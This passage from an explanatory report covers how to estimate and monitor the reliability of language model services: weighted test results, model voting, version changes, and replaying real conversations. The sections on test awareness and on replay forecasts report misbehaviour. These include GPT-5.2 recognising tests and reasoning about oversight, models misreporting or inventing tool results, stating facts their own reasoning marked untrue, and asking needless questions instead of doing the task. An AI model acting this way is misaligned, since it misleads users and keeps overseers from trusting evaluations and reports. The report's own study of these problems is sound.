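Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried the method on four models. The coding domain consisted of MBPP (basic Python problems) and DS-1000 (data science problems). The reasoning domain consisted of BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short passages) and RACE-H (multiple-choice reading questions from school exams). The last column below applies the paper's usage weights to its accuracy figures.

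| Model | MBPP | DS-1000 | BoolQ | RACE-H | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.0% | 49.0% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 42.0% | 90.9% | 55.2% | 68.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.0% | 49.3% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 81.2% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 44.7% | 48.3% | 88.3% | 85.9% | 81.2% |

GPT-4o had the best BoolQ score and by far the worst RACE-H score, so its result in the reasoning domain depends on the mix of the two question types. If RACE-H questions are 10% of use, GPT-4o succeeds on 0.9 × 90.9% + 0.1 × 55.2%, or 87%. If they are 90% of use, it succeeds on 59%. The same change lowers Claude Sonnet 4.5's result only from 89% to 85%.

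The usage weights in this experiment were assumptions. In the main analysis, they were proportional to the size of each question set, which gave reasoning 85% of the total weight and coding 15%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues state that this was only a demonstration and that estimating real usage is a separate problem.

The paper's text also contradicts its table. The text ranks GPT-4o just behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 overall and puts every model's chance of success on the next task at about 80% to 87%, but the table's figures put GPT-4o last, at 68%. The mismatch remains in the accepted 2026 journal version, so the table is the safer source. Even GPT-4o's 55.2% is somewhat suspect, because the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82% on the same questions. A problem with how the test recorded GPT-4o's answers might explain the gap, although the paper treats the low score as a real weakness.

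### Forecasting a run without failures

HIP-LLM can also forecast the chance of completing $N$ tasks without a failure, which is $(1-p)^N$ when the assessor knows the failure probability $p$. For the office assistant's original customers, the chance of completing 20 tasks without a failure is 72% if $p$ is 1.6%, but 26% if $p$ is 6.6%.

When the failure probability $p$ is uncertain, the assessor should average the forecasts for different values of $p$ instead of making one forecast from the average $p$. Suppose $p$ is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. The chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure is 37% if $p$ is 1% and 0.6% if $p$ is 5%, for an average of 19%. A forecast from the average $p$ of 3% would give only 5%.

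A simulation in the paper compares HIP-LLM with simpler methods on artificial data with a known success rate of 58.6%. With 1,900 tests and the correct usage weights, HiBayES's estimate was off by 1.1 points and HIP-LLM's by 0.4 to 1.2, depending on the prior. A basic model that treated each category separately was off by 0.8 points. The 90% intervals were about six points wide, so these differences don't show that any method is more accurate than the others.

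In the results for 19,000 tests, two of HIP-LLM's three central estimates lie outside their own 90% intervals. That should be impossible and suggests an error in the table. Each domain also had only two subdomains, too few to show much about how similar subdomains usually are. A company with hundreds of tests in every category probably loses little by using the plain weighted sum. Partial pooling should help most when there are many small, related categories.

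### Several models working together

Some products give the same request to several models and combine the answers. The weighted sum still applies, but the assessor needs the whole system's failure rate in each category. Tunctürk and colleagues extended HIP-LLM to such systems in November 2026, using their test of models that read chemical hazard statements.

Three models read the same saved web page, and a voting program kept each statement that a majority reported. For simplicity, this calculation counts the vote as a failure whenever at least two models are wrong. If the models fail independently on 1%, 10% and 40% of pages with several hazard statements, which are round figures close to their actual rates, at least two fail on 4.4% of those pages. In most of these cases, the two weaker models outvote the best one. The vote therefore fails much less often than the worst model but more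 often than the best model alone.

The voting program can fail too. If $v$ is its failure probability and $\Phi$ is the chance that at least two models fail, the system's failure probability is

$$v + (1-v)\,\Phi$$

Adding more models can't lower the overall failure rate below $v$. If the voting program fails 5% of the time, the overall failure rate rises from 4.4% to 9.2%, almost as high as the middle model's.

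Each model was tested ten times on each of the nine chemicals. The final column below assumes that 20% of requests are about chemicals with one hazard statement and 80% are about chemicals with several. The ranges come from using different priors and don't include all the sampling error.

| System | Failures, one statement | Failures, several statements | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
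| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, predicted from the three models | – | – | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, from its own results | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The vote did slightly better than predicted because the models never made their mistakes on the same run, which may have been luck. Gemini's failures all came from one chemical and Qwen's from three others, but if the failures had fallen on chemicals at random, the chance of no overlap would have been four in seven. The vote failed only once, when a server error removed Gemini's answer. The two remaining models then had to agree, and one of them left out a hazard statement.

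The results also look more precise than they are, because ten runs on one chemical are not ten independent tests. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each chemical once, the estimated failure probability was 0.4% to 33.5% for GPT-5-mini and 4.8% to 40.7% for the predicted vote. Nine chemicals are too few to show whether the vote is better or worse than GPT-5-mini alone.

Their allowance for shared mistakes may also be too small. It caps the rate of shared mistakes at the best model's failure rate, which is close to zero here, so it has little effect. But the two weaker models could share mistakes that the best one doesn't make. In the round-figure example, if the 40% model also failed on every page where the 10% model failed, the vote would fail on at least 10% of pages instead of 4.4%.

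Tunctürk and colleagues advise developers to compare a group of models with the best single model, and to test the rule that combines the models' answers as they would any other component. They also examined uncertainty about usage by letting the share of single-statement chemicals vary from 5% to 35%, which widened the range for the predicted vote from 2.6 to 3.8 points. In this example, additional test evidence would help more than better usage data.

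### An acceptance record

A combined figure is useful only if readers know what it covers. Zhao's customer-support example includes a record that a company could keep with each decision. All the details are hypothetical:

| Element | Entry for the billing assistant |
|---|---|
| Users and service | Customers of a service that looks up approved information and cannot change accounts |
| One demand | One billing dispute, ending in an answer, a referral, abandonment or a limit on length |
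| Failure | Seriously wrong advice, disclosure of private account details or a false report that the dispute is settled |
| Use | The frequency of each kind of dispute and of the ways customers express it |
| Judging | Rules or a model judge, with experts auditing some cases to measure its errors |
| Dependence | A fresh start for each task, and a record of shared customers and incidents |
| Requirement | An upper 95% bound below 2.5% |
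| Result | An estimate of 1.8% with an upper bound of 2.9%, so the company does not accept the service |
| Validity | The versions tested, a review date and the changes that require a new assessment |

Twelve failures in about 670 independent conversations would give roughly these figures. If the failure rate stayed at 1.8%, the company would need about 1,400 conversations to bring the upper bound below 2.5%. It would have to run a new test of that size rather than extend the old one.

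Zhao's proposed research programme has six parts, and each deals with something the record takes for granted:

- Defining the claim. Independent assessors who read it should mark out the same demands and failures.
- Learning the operational profile. A good profile should help to predict failures in later use, and the assessor can give ranges for shares that are uncertain.
- Measuring the judge's errors, and finding out when an error rate from one language or group of users also applies to another.
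- Modelling the different ways people express the same demand, using evidence such as how users edit their own requests.
- Modelling how outcomes affect one another, within a conversation and between conversations.
- Combining all of this into a bound, and checking the bound against what happens afterwards.

The last part is the hardest, because each kind of uncertainty should widen the bound, and nobody has yet shown how to combine them all reliably for a working language model service. Zhao accepts that there will sometimes be too little data, and that the honest course may then be to report a cautious bound or say that the evidence doesn't support the claim.

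For the office assistant, such a decision can depend heavily on the customer. If the residual category is untested, the assistant's failure probability could be as high as 6.6% for the original customers and 7.7% for the accountancy firm, so neither could accept it under a 2.5% limit. If 300 tests of that category found the 12 failures, the estimate for the original customers would be 1.8%, with an upper 95% bound of about 2.1%, and they could accept the assistant. The accountancy firm still could not, because its estimate would be 2.9%, already above the limit.

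Even a correct figure for a whole firm can mislead the people who work there. A secretary who uses the assistant only for letters has about a 90% chance of getting through 20 requests without a failure, while a bookkeeper who uses it only for calculations has a 36% chance. If the bookkeeper works mainly with payslips, even the 5% failure rate for calculations may be far too low, and the company has only ten tests to judge from.

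## How long does a measured reliability stay valid?

A measured failure rate applies to the model version, users and judging procedure used to measure it. A provider can change a language model service at any time, sometimes without telling customers, so a reliability claim about the service can become outdated much sooner than one about a reactor's software. How much of the old evidence still applies depends on what changed.

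### What each change invalidates

A change to the service alters the chance of failure on each demand, while a change in use alters how often each demand occurs. A new judge alters neither, but it can alter the measured result. For the office assistant in the earlier example, the consequences would be roughly these:

| What changes | Example | What the company has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A new model version | All the tests |
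| Standing instructions | A limit on the length of replies | All the tests, because the instructions apply to every request |
| Retrieval | A new edition of the company rules | Tests of questions about rules |
| Tools | A new calculator | Tests of calculations |
| Filters | A stricter block on medical terms | Tests of requests the filter might block or now let through |
| Users | An accountancy firm buys the assistant | The shares of use, and a check that requests in each category are still similar |
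| Judge | A new judge model | The grading, and the estimate of the judge's errors |

The changes may also affect other categories. For example, a model might start using the new calculator on requests that don't need one. So the company should also run a smaller test of the categories it expects to be unaffected.

### Two documented changes

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one test, the models had to decide whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt told the models to reason step by step, but the June version of GPT-4 no longer did so. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to four, and it classified nearly every number as not prime.

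Half of the test numbers were prime, but only about 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are. On random numbers from that range, the June version would have been right about 89% of the time. The measured drop is therefore a poor estimate of how much worse the service became for a user with a different mix of numbers. *ChatLog* (2023) repeatedly tested ChatGPT on 21 benchmarks during that period and found smaller changes. Chen and colleagues say most of the shifts it reported were below 5%.

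A service can also get worse while its model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its programming assistant in March and April 2026 to three changes in the product:

- From 4 March to 7 April, the default setting gave the model less time to reason.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour.
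- From 16 to 20 April, a new instruction told the model to keep most final replies to 100 words or fewer.

Customers who used the same models through Anthropic's API directly were unaffected, so a reliability claim that named only the model would not have reflected any of the three changes. Tests that start each task in a fresh session would also never trigger the bug.

Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. InfoQ (2026) reports that staff were using different builds from the public one. The instruction about length had passed several weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic found its effect only when it ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Meanwhile, Stella Laurenzo had analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude was doing less research before editing code. InfoQ says Anthropic's account doesn't verify all her claims but closely matches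 the symptoms she reported.

### What carries over to a new version

An assessor who has tested the old version thoroughly will usually have some confidence that the new one is no worse. Some regulation relies on similar reasoning. French railway law, for example, requires a change to leave the system at least as safe as before. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out what claims about the new version's reliability such confidence can support.

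Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old version fails on at most 0.1% of demands, and 90% sure that the new version is no worse. In the worst case, the two beliefs are never both wrong, so the chance that one of them is wrong is 1% + 10%, or 11%. The assessor has set no limit on the new version's failure rate in that case, so it might fail every time. The worst-case chance that the new version fails on the next demand is then 0.89 × 0.1% + 0.11 × 100%, or about 11.1%.

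Tests of the new version soon make such extreme failure rates implausible. The middle column below applies Littlewood and colleagues' formula. The last column ignores the old version and assumes that, before testing, every failure probability is equally plausible, so it is a rough comparison and not a worst case.

| Tests of the new version, all without failure | Worst case, using the old evidence | Estimate from the new tests alone |
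|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 0.14% | 0.98% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 0.10% | 0.01% |

The old evidence is most useful when there are few new tests. The worst case can't fall below 0.1%, because the assessor has not claimed that the old version was better than that. For some safety software, an assessor can go below this limit by arguing that the old system may have had no faults, but nobody could make that argument for a general-purpose language model.

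An assessor who uses their beliefs about the old version's failure rate as the starting point for the new one will be too optimistic, even if the new version is certainly no worse. Suppose the old version's failure rate was equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, and the new version passes 500 tests. A version that fails 1% of the time would have less than a 1% chance of passing them all, so the assessor would practically rule out that rate and estimate a failure rate of 0.11%. But if the old rate was 1%, the new version might have improved to 0.35%. It would then have a 17% chance of passing all the tests, and allowing for this possibility raises the estimate to 0.16%.

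*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends this kind of worst-case reasoning to the chance that software will run without failure in future.

The 90% is hard to justify for a language model. An update can improve one category and harm another, so the assessor needs a separate figure for each. The calculation also assumes that the new version passes every test, which is unlikely in a category where the old version failed on 5% of requests.

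Littlewood and colleagues point out that the same mathematics applies when unchanged software moves to an environment that seems no more demanding. The makers of the Ariane 5 rocket wrongly assumed this about its environment when they reused a guidance unit from Ariane 4. A hospital that relies on a model's record with office workers makes the same kind of assumption.

### How testing can change the results

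Once developers know which categories an assessor tests, they have a reason to concentrate on those. This is good for users if the categories cover most of what people do, but it can make the model less reliable for other uses. Suppose the office assistant's developer cuts the failure rate in all three tested categories by a fifth. Their contribution to the overall failure rate falls from 1.6 to 1.3 percentage points. If the failure rate in the residual category rises from 4% to 20% at the same time, the overall rate goes up from 1.8% to 2.3%, although every published figure has improved.

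Choosing between versions by their scores can also make the winning score misleading. Suppose a developer has 20 versions that all fail on 5% of demands, and gives each one 300 tests. By luck, the best-scoring version will typically have a measured failure rate of about 2.8%. The developer can get an unbiased figure by testing the chosen version once on a fresh sample.

Models can also often tell a test from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. They asked separate copies of the model to classify conversations as tests or real use, and searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it was thinking about being tested or about how its overseers would judge it. Replayed conversations are real ones in which the model writes a new reply.

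| Source | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions a test of its conduct | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly working against instructions) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for exploiting flaws in scoring | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
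| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The classifier relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its results show that the model can recognise tests when asked to, but not that it does so unprompted or behaves differently as a result. But OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some tests of their conduct. The problem seems smaller for a mathematics test, where reasoning about being tested was rare and had almost no effect on the model's decisions. These rates are for one model, and newer models could be better at recognising tests.

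A good test result can also change how people use the system. The bookkeeping assistant in the earlier example failed more often after users gave it harder work. People who trust a system may also check its answers less. Suppose a model gets 2% of answers wrong, and users check 80% of its answers and catch every mistake in them. Then 0.4% of all answers are wrong and unnoticed. If users check only 20% because of a good test result, that share rises to 1.6%, even though the model's error rate is still 2%.

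### Why an average doesn't limit attackers

An attacker, like the thief at the grocer's till, chooses inputs because they cause failures. If the overall failure probability is $p$ and one input $x$ has frequency $P(x)$, that input contributes $P(x)F(x)$ to the total. The chance of failure on it therefore satisfies

$$F(x) \le \frac{p}{P(x)}$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.1%. If an input makes up 1% of all use, the model can fail on it at most 10% of the time. If the input makes up only one request in a billion, the formula gives a limit of a million, which doesn't constrain the failure rate because a probability can't be more than 1. The model could then fail on that input every time, and an attacker who finds it can send it as often as they like.

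Attackers can also keep trying. An attack that works once in 100 attempts has a 95% chance of working at least once in 300.

Records of past attacks don't solve the problem. If 1% of last month's attacks succeeded and someone publishes a method that works 90% of the time, the 1% figure no longer predicts how often attacks will succeed. After the provider blocks that method, attackers will look for another. Zhao therefore suggests game theory, which studies how each side responds to the other, as one possible basis for a security claim. A provider can also hire skilled people to attack the system and report how much effort they needed. Customers can use that report to judge how well the system might resist attackers with similar skill and time, but not how often future attacks will succeed.

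### Replaying real conversations on a new model

A provider can estimate how a new model will behave by having it answer recent requests from real users. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tested this on releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Their method works as follows:

1. Software removes account details and other identifying information from recent conversations.
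2. It picks user messages at random, keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. A separate automated audit looks for new kinds.
5. After the release, the researchers apply the same checks to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

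Replaying only one reply avoids a mismatch between the user's later messages and what the new model said, but it can't show how a long conversation with the new model would develop. The sample also left out business customers, conversations with attachments, temporary chats, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

The quality of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied by category. The table shows the two categories in which the forecasts most improved on assuming the rate would stay the same as the old model's, and the two in which they did worst against that assumption. The figures are cases per 100,000 replies.

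| Misbehaviour | Old model's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning indicated were untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using web search as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The last forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that nothing would change, although they beat that assumption in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half. They were more useful for predicting the direction of change. Across three releases, they correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in the rates of prohibited content, compared with seven for a set of prompts that OpenAI had chosen for their difficulty.

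Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real service. The researchers could tell because replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations on GPT-5.4 should have reproduced its actual rates, but sometimes didn't. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers also revised their software and forecasts after the release but before looking at the results, so the test was blind but not entirely a forecast made in advance.

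In these rates, a false statement counts as misbehaviour only if the model's reasoning indicates that the statement is false, so the rates exclude other factual mistakes and are not failure probabilities. A provider could use the same replay method to measure reliability if experts, or a judge with a measured error rate, also looked for ordinary failures. Even then, a replay of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million conversations.

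Replay is harder for agents, because their actions depend on files and websites that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past responses. A model asked to tell real runs from imitations picked the imitation as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without those aids, the figure was 11.6%.

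Outside assessors can replay public conversations instead. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 conversations that volunteers contributed to the WildChat collection in 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts for three recent models were wrong by a factor of about three on average. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents, so old chats are a poor substitute for records of newer kinds of use.

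### When to test again

A provider can decide in advance what will trigger new tests, such as a new model or a review date. A review date is useful even if nobody announces a change. For a typical category, Williams and colleagues found that the rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Updates to the model's instructions may explain some of the variation during a deployment.

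A company can use the reliability calculation to decide how much use can change before it reassesses the system. With its residual category tested, the office assistant has an estimated failure rate of 1.8% and an upper bound of about 2.1%, while its limit is 2.5%. Calculations are 15% of use. If calculations replace some of the letters, the upper bound reaches 2.5% when calculations make up about 21% of use. The company could therefore reassess whenever their share passes 20%.

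Changes to the judge need a separate check. The provider can regrade a fixed set of old answers with the new judge. Williams and colleagues had to recompute some of GPT-5's published rates because OpenAI had changed its graders since publishing them.

Anthropic now plans to release some changes gradually. If a random tenth of users get the new version first, the provider can compare the two versions over the same week, so a seasonal change in what people ask is less likely to be mistaken for a change in the model.

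Frequent checks make false alarms likely. Suppose a provider tests a new sample each week and raises an alarm whenever the result would have only a 5% chance of occurring if nothing had changed. Over 52 weeks, the provider has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm. Repeating an acceptance test also makes a bad version more likely to pass. If the version has a 5% chance of passing each test, it has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten.

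Sequential methods allow for repeated looks at the data. The statistician Abraham Wald developed an influential one in the 1940s, and a simple version works like a bet. Suppose a provider accepts a failure rate of 2% and wants to know if it rises to 4%. It starts with a score of 1 and has experts judge random answers one at a time. Each failure multiplies the score by 4 ÷ 2 = 2, and each success multiplies it by 96 ÷ 98, or about 0.98. If the true rate is 2%, the average multiplier is

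$$0.02 \times 2 + 0.98 \times \frac{96}{98} = 1$$

so the bet is fair. A gambler who starts a fair game with one coin and can't go into debt has at most a one in 20 chance of ever having 20 coins. The provider can therefore look at the score after every answer and raise an alarm when it reaches 20. The chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. If the failure rate is 4% from the start, the alarm will come after about 400 answers on average.

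The score usually falls while the service is working well, so a long good period delays the alarm if the service later gets worse. A common solution is to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This version will eventually raise a false alarm, so the provider needs a higher threshold, which it can set according to how often it is willing to investigate one.

To look for the cause of an alarm, the provider can run the new requests on the old version, if that version is still available. If the old version fails just as often, either the requests have become harder or the judge has become stricter. Grading the stored answers again will help show which.
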